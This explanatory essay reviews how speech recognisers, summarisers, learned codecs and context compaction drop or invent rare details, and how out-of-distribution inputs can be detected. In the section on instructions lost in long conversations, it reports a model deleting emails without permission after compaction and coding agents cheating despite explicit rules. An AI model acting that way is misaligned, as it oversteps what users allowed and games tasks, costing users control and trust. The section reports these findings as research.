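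Speech recognisers also often get very short answers wrong. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports an error rate of more than 94% on "yes/no" cues. If Mrs K. answers "mm-hm" when a doctor asks whether she takes an ACE inhibitor, and the transcript omits it, a summariser cannot recover her answer.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* measured how often an interpreter's mistakes reach the notes written by two commercial scribes. The researchers scripted the mistakes into simulated consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. More than half appeared in the notes. Mistakes in interpreting the patient appeared more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician. One plausible reason is that the scribes also received the clinician's original English, and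 the researchers mention that many speech systems are trained mostly on English. Mistakes that did not appear were not necessarily corrected, since a scribe can also avoid a mistake by leaving out the whole subject.

Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describe similar problems. Several mention misspelt "less common medications", including chemotherapy drugs, and some link wrong terms to accents or unclear audio. Others had to correct notes that attributed one person's history to another, such as a spouse's transplant to the patient. The interviews show that such errors occur in practice, but not how often.

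### Do accents matter?

The most direct test of accents found no significant effect on the notes. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, researchers compared a scribe's notes on primary care consultations, simulated in 2025, with checked transcripts. To test accents, they generated spoken versions of five consultation scripts, using different doctor and patient combinations of seven voices, including a neutral synthetic one. Because the words stayed the same, any difference in the notes should come from the voices.

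The total number of errors did not differ significantly by the patient's accent (*p* = 0.851) or the doctor's (*p* = 0.98). Most errors were omissions; hallucinations and factual inaccuracies were rare. Omissions were slightly more common for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents, with a median of 3 per note, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a 2025 scribe could cope with a range of clear, fluent accents. Every voice read the same script, so the evidence doesn't cover dialect, which changes words and grammar as well as sounds. It also doesn't cover accented speech in a noisy room.

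Communication style made no significant difference either. Actors played each of four scenarios with five different patient personalities, and the median number of errors ranged from 1.5 for conscientious patients to 3.5 for extraverted ones. With only four consultations per personality, the test could have missed a sizeable effect, so this is weaker evidence of no effect than the result for accents.

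*Accents Still Confuse AI* found that Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, and a variant called WhisperX made significantly more errors on clinical texts when non-native speakers of English read them. This seems to contradict the scribe study's result on accents, but that study evaluated notes rather than transcripts. GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy when it was used to correct the transcripts, and a summariser may correct some of the same errors without being instructed to.

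Such repair relies on the model's prior. A language model can correct "high blood pleasure" to "high blood pressure" because the correct phrase is so common, but the same prior could lead it to replace a garbled "icatibant" with the name of a better-known drug, as in the cough example. A test of this kind should therefore score rare words separately.

*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), an older study of dialect, found that 4 of 16 transcribed conversations contained a sentence nobody had said. In one, a woman talked about her mother's death, and the transcript added "My wife, whom I loved so much." The researchers saw no pattern in when these sentences appeared and did not think the problem was specific to Swiss German.

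### Speech impairments

The scribe study found a much larger effect for speech impairments than for accents. The system recognised speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder almost perfectly, but it did markedly worse with those who had a phonological impairment (*p* < 0.001). People with this impairment systematically drop or swap sounds, for example saying "tar" for "car". This often produces a different real word, which may be why their speech is so hard to recognise. The recordings were not medical consultations, so the scribe produced only transcripts, and nobody knows how many errors would have reached a note.

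The severity of a speech impairment matters as much as its type. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on speech from people with dysarthria, which is caused by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles. Four were conventional recognisers, including Whisper large-v3. The other four were language models that accept audio: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

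For mild dysarthria, the leading services had word error rates of about 1–2%, close to those for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had a rate above 51%. The study had only eight speakers, four with severe dysarthria, so the exact figures could change a good deal with other people, but a gap of about 50 points is unlikely to disappear.

With default settings, language models had no advantage on severe dysarthria, even though they can use context to guess an unclear word. GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language, and an instruction to transcribe word for word cut its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by preventing these switches. The same kind of instruction did not consistently help the Gemini models and sometimes made them worse.

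*Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports better results for language models. Whisper alone had error rates of 38% and 40% on two collections of dysarthric speech, while Whisper combined with Vicuna, an open language model, had error rates of 21% and 26%. The two studies may not conflict, because Alsayegh and Masood used off-the-shelf services that had not been adapted to dysarthric speech.

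Adapting a model to one speaker helps a great deal. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) compared several versions of Whisper-medium. The table shows their average word error rates on dysarthric speakers.

| What the model had learned from | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Typical speech only | 61.4% |
| Other people with dysarthria | 45.5% |
| The speaker's own recordings | 31.1% |
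| Other people with dysarthria, then the speaker's own recordings | 28.4% |

The last figure looks slightly better than it should, because it uses the best available model for each speaker. Even so, recordings of other people with dysarthria brought only about half the improvement. Much of what makes such speech difficult is specific to the individual, so a developer can't solve the problem just by collecting more dysarthric speech.

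The 28.4% came from training only the part of the model that processes sound. Training only the part that produces language gave 44.5%. In terms of Bayes' rule, improving the likelihood helped far more than improving the prior. The recogniser mainly needed to learn how this person pronounces words, as it could already distinguish plausible sentences from implausible ones.

A speech recogniser that does well on average can still do badly for a particular speaker. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), Paulo, who has a speech disorder, tried several sizes of Whisper on his own voice, and all of them did very badly. His colleague Fernando, who has no speech disorder, got very good transcripts from Whisper.

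### Sentences invented during pauses

A recogniser can also write sentences when nobody is speaking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this in recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and of a control group. They put 13,140 short segments through Whisper in April and May 2023 and found invented text in 187 of them, or 1.4%. The invented text was harmful in 38% of these cases, for example because it described violence or made up a relationship or an illness.

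One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper invented the next steps of a recipe. Another speaker stopped after "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" That phrase presumably comes from subtitles of online videos. Like the copyright notice that PEGASUS produced from noisy news articles, it is text that a model is likely to write when the input provides no guidance.

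Invented text was more common for people whose recordings had a larger share of silence. Segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 12 words in 15.5 seconds, compared with 16 words in 7.8 seconds for the control group. Long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia, so these speakers are affected more by a failure that has nothing to do with their words.

The 1.4% is probably an underestimate. The researchers ran the same audio twice and looked for passages that differed, since Whisper often invents something new each time. This would miss an invented stock phrase that came out identically in both runs. The rate is per segment, and each segment was about one sentence long. If a consultation had 100 such segments and the inventions were independent, about three in four consultations would contain at least one.

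A paper by the same group shows why the date of a test matters. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that six commercial services had word error rates 6–10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for a control group. The gap remained when they matched the groups for age, education, background noise and other factors. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, and at least one of the services has since replaced its model twice.

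Mei and colleagues also question what counts as a correct transcript. One speaker with aphasia said, "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball." Some speakers would want the transcript to leave out the false starts, but a therapist assessing the aphasia would need them. The word error rate depends on which version the testers treat as correct. False starts can also carry information a summariser needs. For example, a clinician may withdraw a suggested treatment, but a scribe may still record it as given.

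### Has anyone fixed Whisper?

*CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, invented no harmful text on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but it got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them. Its developers removed these loops by deleting every word shorter than 50 milliseconds, since no real word is that short. This is encouraging, but the developers tested their own system on known failures, and new recordings might cause different ones.

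Later studies have mostly used audio without speech, such as background noise, so any text in the transcript is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the phrases that Whisper most often invents, so that a filter can remove them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the 2025 study found Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such inputs, often subtitle phrases, fillers or applause markers.

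On another set of recordings, the figure for the same model was 86.9%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced it to 27.3% without retraining Whisper. They used a second network to break Whisper's internal numbers into simpler features, found the features that go with invented text, and adjusted them while Whisper was running. Accuracy on real speech fell only slightly. The smaller Whisper model had a lower rate than the larger one both before the adjustment (72.6%) and after it (14.1%).

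The difference between 40.3% and 86.9% for one model suggests the rate depends heavily on the sounds and settings chosen. Neither figure applies directly to a patient who pauses between words, because the speech on either side of a pause gives the recogniser some guidance.

Whisper large-v3 is from 2023, but the problem is still relevant. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Whisper remains in wide use and that developers have trained other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on its transcripts. If those transcripts contain invented sentences, the new models may learn to produce invented sentences too.

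### What patients say about their lives

Even with a perfect transcript, a summariser may leave out whatever is particular to the patient. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026) interviewed 10 patients and 8 clinicians about which personal information belongs in a summary, and settled on five areas: daily routines, support from others, health goals and challenges, emotional health, and sources of meaning. Some older patients, for example, linked their independence with a wish to avoid residential care.

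Clinicians then wrote reference summaries of real consultations about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Five small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters summarised 72 of these consultations. Their prompt followed the clinicians' guideline, so it asked for the personal information. In some runs it also included up to three examples.

The best model was Llama 3.1 8B with three examples. Two reviewers compared its summaries with the clinicians' without knowing which was which, on a scale from −5 (the clinician's is much better) to +5 (the model's is much better).

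| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | +0.6 |
| Completeness | −0.6 |
| Fluency | −0.6 |
| Correctness | −2.5 |
| Patient-centredness | −4.0 |

The transcripts covered an average of 3.6 areas of personal information, and the model's summaries covered 0.8. Of the 72 summaries, 35 (49%) contained no personal information, although only one consultation had none. The completeness score barely reflected this, so a test of completeness alone could miss the loss of nearly everything the patient said about their life.

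The researchers suggest that biomedical content dominates the models' training data. This may be part of the explanation, but they also note that none of the five models had trained on clinical summaries from health records. General text also says a lot about people's families and work. The models may have learned from other sources that a medical summary is about diseases and drugs, or they may have been too small to follow a long instruction. Larger models might do much better, but the researchers could not test commercial ones because the hospital's privacy rules prevented them from sending the conversations to outside companies.

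Less detailed evidence suggests that commercial scribes have the same problem. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes a review of 27 articles, which found that AI summaries tend to prioritise clinical information, sometimes over the patient's own account. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) reports high overall accuracy and large differences between products, but advises clinicians to check for missing psychosocial details and medicines.

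### One voice among many

A view can also be unusual because few people in the source hold it. Suppose a clinic asks 200 patients about replacing visits with telephone calls. 180 like the idea because it saves them a journey, and 20 object because they are deaf or have a speech impairment. A summariser that writes "Patients welcomed the change" describes the majority correctly but omits the objections, which are the most important finding.

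One way to measure this is to compare a group's share of the summary with its share of the comments:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of the summary}}{\text{share of the comments}}$$

A value of 1 means that the group gets space in proportion to its size. *R* is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 if one of the summary's ten sentences is about the objection, and 0 if none is. In a three-sentence summary, one sentence about the objection gives an *R* of 3.3, which looks like a bias towards the minority, even though leaving the sentence out would be worse.

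Coverage is therefore a more sensible measure for short summaries. It is the percentage of each group's comments whose main point a reader can find in the summary. "Patients welcomed the shorter journeys" would cover 100% of the majority's comments and none of the minority's. Coverage also has a weakness, which is that a summary can mention an objection so vaguely that a reader won't act on it, and for that reason a sentence like "Some patients had concerns" should not count.

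Being rare in the source is different from being rare in the training data, as with "None of them helped" in Mrs K.'s letter. The objection that deaf people can't use the telephone appears in few of these 200 comments, but it is familiar. Conversely, most people in a village can make a complaint that hardly anyone has made elsewhere.

An experiment could separate the two causes by changing how many patients hold each view while keeping the wording of the comments the same. If the summariser drops the objection when 20 people make it but keeps it when 180 do, it is responding to how common each view is in the input. If it still plays down the objection when 180 do, the cause is more likely to be its training.

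## Do learned compressors of images, sound and prompts fail in the same way?

Image and sound codecs are easier to judge than summarisers. A codec's output should match its input, so any difference is an error, whereas people can disagree about what belongs in a summary of 200 patients' comments.

Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, compare learned image codecs with JPEG, the most popular lossy image format for decades. Both work in three steps:

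1. An encoder converts the picture into a list of numbers.
2. The codec rounds these numbers, which loses information, and packs the rounded values into as few bits as it can.
3. A decoder rebuilds a picture from the rounded values.

JPEG uses fixed formulas for this. A learned codec uses neural networks, which developers train on a large collection of pictures to minimise

$$L = R + \lambda D$$

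Here *R* is the average number of bits per picture, *D* is the average distortion (the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture), and *λ* sets the trade-off between them. A rare kind of picture has little influence on either average, just as a rare kind of input has little influence on a summariser's training loss.

### Blurred, or sharp and wrong

Suppose that the stored code *c* for a small smudge fits either a 6 or an 8, and that 70% of such smudges in the training pictures were a 6. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by returning the average of all possible originals *x*, weighted by their probability:

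$$\hat{x} = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,x$$

The result is a blurred mix of 70% six and 30% eight. A decoder trained to produce realistic pictures would be penalised for such a blur, so it returns a crisp digit, most likely a six. If the original was an eight, the picture is wrong but doesn't look damaged.

How a learned codec fails depends on what its decoder was trained for. *SDGIC* (2025) reports that at very low bitrates, conventional codecs and learned codecs trained for pixel accuracy usually produce oversmoothed images, while several generative codecs distort written characters.

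Hofer and Böhme report that HiFiC, a generative codec from 2020, changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664 when it compressed a 4.1 MB picture to 159 kB. Both people and Google's text recognition read the new digits easily. JPEG at the same file size made the digits hard to read, so viewers could at least tell not to rely on them.

The researchers inspected 552 pictures and found changes of meaning with all five learned codecs they tried. An 8 on a camera lens became a 6, a cross vanished from a church tower, and arrow-shaped traffic lights became round ones. Round lights are presumably more common, so that error looks like the replacement of a rare form with a common one. That would not explain the confusion of 2264 with 2254, since 2254 is no more typical a number. The researchers picked out examples by eye and give no error rate. Newer decoders still carry the risk. According to the review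 *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026), reconstructions can look perfectly realistic and yet differ substantially from the original, especially at low bitrates.

*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) notes that an ideal generative decoder could return a realistic picture even if it received no bits, though the picture would show something other than the original. That would be the visual equivalent of the copyright notice that PEGASUS wrote for noisy articles. The paper found that real codecs do worse. Below the bitrates for which their developers had reported results, they warped objects into implausible shapes and lost important ones, so extreme compression can make the damage visible again.

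### The Xerox copiers

Codecs without any neural network can also make clean-looking errors. In July 2013, David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine and found wrong floor areas in the copy. One room measured about 22 square metres, and a much larger room next to it was labelled 14. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also shows a cost table in which 65 had become 85. He had switched text recognition off, so the machine altered the picture itself.

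The scans used JBIG2, an image format designed for pages of text. The software cut each page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, stored one patch per group and reused it for the others. This saves a lot of space, because a page contains many copies of each character. But if a 6 ends up in a group with the 8s, a sharp 8 appears in its place. JBIG2 also has a lossless mode, which stores the differences between each patch and the patch that replaced it, but Xerox seems to have left that step out.

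Xerox first said the factory settings were safe. After Kriesel reproduced the error with those settings, the company confirmed an eight-year-old bug that affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

Like generative codecs, the copiers could replace a detail with a similar one that looked right. But they took the replacement from the same page, so it made no difference which digits were common in other documents. A learned codec can fill gaps in any picture by drawing on its training data. It is also harder to repair, because it can't work without what it has learned, whereas Xerox could remove the pattern matching.

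### Unfamiliar pictures

Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, tested whether unusual pictures cause more trouble for learned codecs than for older ones. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, blur and noise, to ordinary photographs, each at five levels of severity. For brightness values between 0 and 1, they scored the results by

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

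A higher PSNR is better, and each 10-point increase means the squared error is ten times smaller. The table gives approximate scores for JPEG, JPEG2000 and two learned codecs across a range of file sizes. Each score compares the codec's output with the corrupted picture it was given.

| Input | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 28–42 |
| Snow | 22–40 |
| Glass blur | 25–48 |
| Noise, mildest level | low 20s |
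| Noise, most severe level | 14 at most |

Blurred pictures were often easier to compress than clean ones, probably because they contain less detail. Noisy pictures were hard for all four codecs because random speckle is improbable and so takes many bits to store. The severity of the noise mattered much more than the choice of codec. Unfamiliar pictures are therefore not always hard to compress, and some are hard for both learned and non-learned codecs.

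The learned codecs removed more of the noise, which the researchers attribute to patterns in the codecs' training images. This improves grainy photographs, but it could also erase real texture that looks like noise.

### Small abnormalities in medical scans

An MRI scanner can work faster if it takes only some of the usual measurements and software fills in the rest. The software's task is much like a decoder's, since many different images can fit the measurements it has.

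An early study, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), added small letters and symbols to scans to test whether they survived reconstruction. None were visible in one network's reconstructions. Two other networks, Deep MRI and AUTOMAP, preserved them, even though Deep MRI had never been trained on images with such symbols. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the networks worked from different kinds of measurement, but Deep MRI's result shows that a learned system can preserve a kind of detail that was absent from its training data.

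*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) reports that the organisers of the second fastMRI challenge, a public competition, found that many of the top models invented features. The organisers also noticed that the models could make real abnormalities look normal, much as a text summariser might replace "hereditary angioedema" with "allergy". SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, did not reveal these errors.

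Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Mind the Detail* that newer methods, including diffusion models, can still miss small and rare abnormalities. Generating several images with a diffusion model doesn't always help, because all of them may lack the abnormality. The researchers therefore search for images that fit the scanner's measurements equally well but differ in medically meaningful ways.

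*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a review of 263 studies, reports that pixel-based scores fail to detect erased lesions. Erasing a small lesion adds little to the average error. For example, a lesion in a 256 by 256 pixel image might cover 25 pixels and be 0.2 brighter than the tissue around it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reconstruction has a mean squared error of 0.001 without counting the lesion, its PSNR is 30.00 dB. Erasing the lesion adds 25 × 0.2² = 1 to the total squared error across all 65,536 pixels, which lowers the PSNR to 29.93 dB. The review adds that the standard benchmarks lack acute disease, so they contain few lesions that a reconstruction could erase.

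### Speech codecs

The most compact speech codecs make errors much like those of the Xerox copiers. Yi and Kim (2026, *From Hallucination to Articulation*) built a codec that represents the content of speech with only 32 or 64 stored patterns. If no pattern fits a speech sound well, the decoder may produce a different sound that is clear and plausible. Yi and Kim call this "phoneme hallucination".

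After a codec compressed speech to 187.5 bits per second, Whisper large-v3 misrecognised 3.0% of the words, compared with 0.95% in the original recordings. Another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, misrecognised 8.8% after compression and 1.7% in the originals. Whisper may have corrected some of the wrong sounds from context, so its score may understate the damage. The codec had been trained on recordings of one woman reading aloud and was tested on the same voice, so strong compression was enough to cause the errors without unusual input.

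Language models can help reduce these errors. When Yi and Kim used a small Whisper model to guide the codec's training, the 8.8% fell to 4.6%. *SPG-Codec* (2026) uses Whisper similarly and reports about 26% fewer phoneme hallucinations at 1,500 bits per second. For rare names, this guidance carries the same risk as correcting a transcript from context.

Unfamiliar languages are less of a problem than one might expect. In *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the same codec on different collections and tested it on clean recordings of single speakers. The table shows a Whisper recogniser's word error rates on the codec's output.

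| Codec trained on | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| English speech only | 1.94% | 4.71% |
| Speech in eight languages | 2.34% | 6.17% |
| Eight languages and other sounds | 2.31% | 4.83% |
| No codec (original recordings) | 2.66% | 4.60% |

The codec trained only on English also came first on most other measures for both languages. Small differences mean little, since the Spanish recordings apparently became easier to recognise after compression. Still, there is no sign that leaving Spanish and German, which are near OOD inputs, out of the training data made the codec worse at compressing them. It did do worse on far OOD inputs such as music, animal calls and other non-speech sounds, and adding such sounds to the training data helped.

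Real conversations are harder for neural codecs. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested seven of them, including on conversations in African-accented English. Whisper's word error rate was 17.3% on the original recordings, 28–30% after the best codecs and 76% after SemantiCodec at its most compact setting. The test had no comparison group of speakers with accents common in the training data, so it can't show how much of the increase in errors came from the accents. Spontaneous speech and very low bitrates probably account for some of it.

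Sound quality predicted these losses poorly. One setting of the WavTokenizer codec ranked first on NISQA, an automatic estimate of how good speech sounds to people, but the speech recogniser Whisper got 68% of the words wrong when it transcribed the codec's output. Measures that compare the output with the original recording predicted the word errors much better.

Okocha and Grant also adapted one codec, DAC, with about 35 hours of African-accented speech. This lowered Whisper's error rate from 21.2% to 17.8%, almost back to the rate for uncompressed speech, which suggests that much of the damage is avoidable. In the main comparison, Whisper's error rate with the unadapted codec was 29.7% at the same bitrate, so the two experiments evidently differed in some way.

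Tests of neural codecs on disordered speech appear to be very scarce. *Adaptive Multi-Rate Compression Effects on Vowel Analysis* (Ireland, Knuepffer and McBride, 2015) examined how an older, non-neural phone codec changes the vowel features that software uses to detect voice disorders. *Enhancing Pathological Speech through Articulatory Bottlenecks* (Pollio San Pedro, Perrotin and Hueber, 2026) used a compact learned representation to make dysarthric speech clearer. The method worked on artificial dysarthria but had limited benefit for natural dysarthria. Results from a codec test on simulated disordered speech might likewise not hold for natural speech.

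### Instructions that disappear from long conversations

Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so developers also compress what goes into them. Some methods shorten a prompt by deleting tokens, and one deletes the tokens that a language model can predict most easily. It should therefore keep "icatibant", but it might delete words from "None of them helped" because they are all very common. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) found that current methods had difficulty keeping key details. One type of method preserved 2.7 times as many entities after the researchers changed it to give finer control over what it compressed.

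For long sessions, the usual method is compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and then continues from the summary alone. Of these cases, compaction is the most similar to ordinary summarising. The summary must also include the user's instructions, because the model no longer has access to the original conversation.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13, so losing it was only part of the problem.

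In a larger test, the researchers inserted instructions of this kind into long histories, and the methods tested kept only 17% of them on average. That average includes crude methods that kept almost none. The chat histories were also artificial, each made by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an instruction from the first conversation as out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions that occurred naturally in programming tasks.

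Commercial systems seem to do better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions with coding agents (models that write and run programs) and found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 user instructions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

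They also had newer models build programs under three rules against cheating. The prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of this rise may come from a changing mix of models, since not every run reached 30 summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

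Despite these losses, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks whether they compacted often or rarely. Both could reread their own program files to see what they had built, but those files didn't record what the user had forbidden. The lost rules don't explain the cheating, because it began before the first compaction.

Neither study tested whether rare instructions are lost more often than common ones, and "don't delete anything yet" is a common kind of sentence. Instructions given only once seem to be at greater risk. Wang and colleagues found that repeating an instruction helped, as did placing it near the end of the conversation or marking it as important. Coding agents also lost some types of instruction more often than others. The letter's "Mrs K. must not take ACE inhibitors" resembles the type they lost most often, since it appears once and says what not to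 do.

### From codecs back to letters

A codec's decoder has no access to the original, so it has to fill in any detail missing from the code. A summariser has the whole letter available while it writes and could copy "icatibant" piece by piece. Codec errors are therefore a good model for a scribe working from unclear audio, but they are little help in estimating how often a summariser will replace a clearly typed drug name.

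More space also helps a codec, but a summary can't benefit as fully because it has to stay short. SemantiCodec's word error rate fell from 76% to 36% when its bitrate rose from 0.31 to 1.40 kilobits per second.

When a summary omits something, the decoder is better compared to the reader. A doctor who reads only that Mrs K.'s tongue swelled and that she received adrenaline will probably assume the most common cause, an allergy, even if every statement in the summary is true.

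JBIG2's lossless mode stores corrections alongside the reused patches, and a similar remedy might work for summarisers. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect the user's instructions from a conversation in a separate list and attach it to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. A medical summariser could copy diagnoses, medicines and warnings word for word into a list below the summary. That list would preserve icatibant and the warning about ACE inhibitors, but it would leave out "None of them helped", which isn't a diagnosis, a medicine or a warning.

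## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

No list of diagnoses and warnings will cover every sentence that matters, so it would help if a summariser could recognise an unusual letter and pass it to a person. The usual approach is to calculate an OOD score, a number that should be high when an input is unlike the training data. Researchers judge such a score mainly by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the familiar input scores higher more often than not.

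### Perplexity as an alarm

A natural candidate is perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a summary *y* of *T* tokens, written from a document *x*, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)\right)$$

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. Training lowers the perplexity of text like the training summaries, so one might expect perplexity to rise when the document is strange. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates these probabilities as it writes.

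In 2022, Ren and colleagues tested this idea on PEGASUS, fine-tuned only on BBC articles. They measured the perplexity of the summary, not of the document, which PEGASUS's encoder reads without predicting its words. Perplexity separated BBC articles fairly well from chat conversations (AUROC 0.851) and Reddit posts (0.909). It did much worse on news from other publishers, with 0.665 for Newsroom, a collection from 38 publications, and 0.424 for CNN/Daily Mail. A score below 0.5 means that the summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles tended to have a lower perplexity than those of BBC articles.

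One possible reason is that a bad summary can be very predictable. Suppose the model gives the first token of "All images are copyrighted." a probability of 0.1 and each of the five remaining tokens 0.99. The perplexity is about 1.5, while a good summary in which every token has a probability of 0.4 has a perplexity of 2.5, so the bad one looks more familiar. But stock phrases were only a small part of the damage in the noise experiment, so they probably don't explain the whole result.

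Two output-based scores that are more elaborate than perplexity did slightly better on CNN/Daily Mail, but neither beat guessing. Using a separate model to check whether the article supported the summary gave an AUROC of 0.440. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs of the summariser, with random parts of the network switched off each time, gave 0.497.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replicated the original perplexity result with the same type of model, getting 0.417 for CNN/Daily Mail. Results for translation were less consistent. Both groups trained a small English-to-French model on the same collection and tested it on texts about information technology, but Ren and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.343 for perplexity, while Hofmann and colleagues report 0.913.

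Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity suits translation because a sentence has few correct translations, while a document has many good summaries. A model can therefore be unsure how to word a summary even when the document is familiar. This explanation is plausible for their results, but it doesn't fit the earlier translation model. The two models differed in several ways, including the length of training (2 million steps against 100,000), and one or more of these differences evidently determined whether perplexity was useful or misleading.

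### Measuring the distance to the training data

Ren and colleagues proposed looking at the model's embeddings instead:

1. The encoder reads a document and gives each token an embedding. The average of these is the document's embedding, *z*.
2. The researchers do the same for 10,000 BBC articles from the training set and fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*. The matrix records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
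3. They fit another Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4, a broad collection of web pages.
4. For a new document, they measure the distance to each Gaussian and subtract one from the other.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance (in its squared form), which counts a deviation as large if it is large compared with the normal variation in that direction:

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

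The final score is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}_{\text{in}}(z) - \text{MD}_{0}(z)$$

Here MD_in is the distance to the training articles and MD_0 is the distance to the web pages. A positive score suggests that the document is unfamiliar.

If an embedding were a single number, the Mahalanobis distance would be the squared difference from the mean, divided by the variance. Suppose the training articles have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the web pages have a mean of 3 and a variance of 9. A document at 4 scores

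$$\frac{(4-0)^2}{1} - \frac{(4-3)^2}{9} = 16 - 0.11 \approx 15.9$$

so it looks much more like a web page than a training article. A document at 0.5 scores 0.25 − 0.69 ≈ −0.44 and looks familiar. A document at 1 scores 0.56, although it is only one standard deviation from the training mean. In practice, developers should therefore choose the alarm threshold by looking at the scores of familiar documents.

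The subtraction removes oddities that are equally unusual in both collections. Suppose that embeddings contain a second number, unrelated to the first, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both collections. If a document's second number is 5, it adds 25 to both distances, and the two cancel. This is useful if the number reflects something unimportant, but it also means that a disease equally rare in both collections doesn't raise the score.

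The same method works on summaries. The researchers fitted one Gaussian to the human-written summaries in the training set and the other to the model's summaries of web pages. They also tried a simple binary classifier (logistic regression) that learns to separate training-set embeddings from web-page embeddings.

The table gives the AUROCs. It leaves out a fifth test set, ForumSum, because Hofmann and colleagues report its retraction.

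| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Chat (SAMSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| MD, document | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| RMD, document | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| RMD, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Binary classifier, document | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Binary classifier, summary | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

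All the embedding methods detected the far shifts almost perfectly, and subtracting the background distance helped most on the near ones. RMD worked better when computed from the summary than from the document. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from human-written ones.

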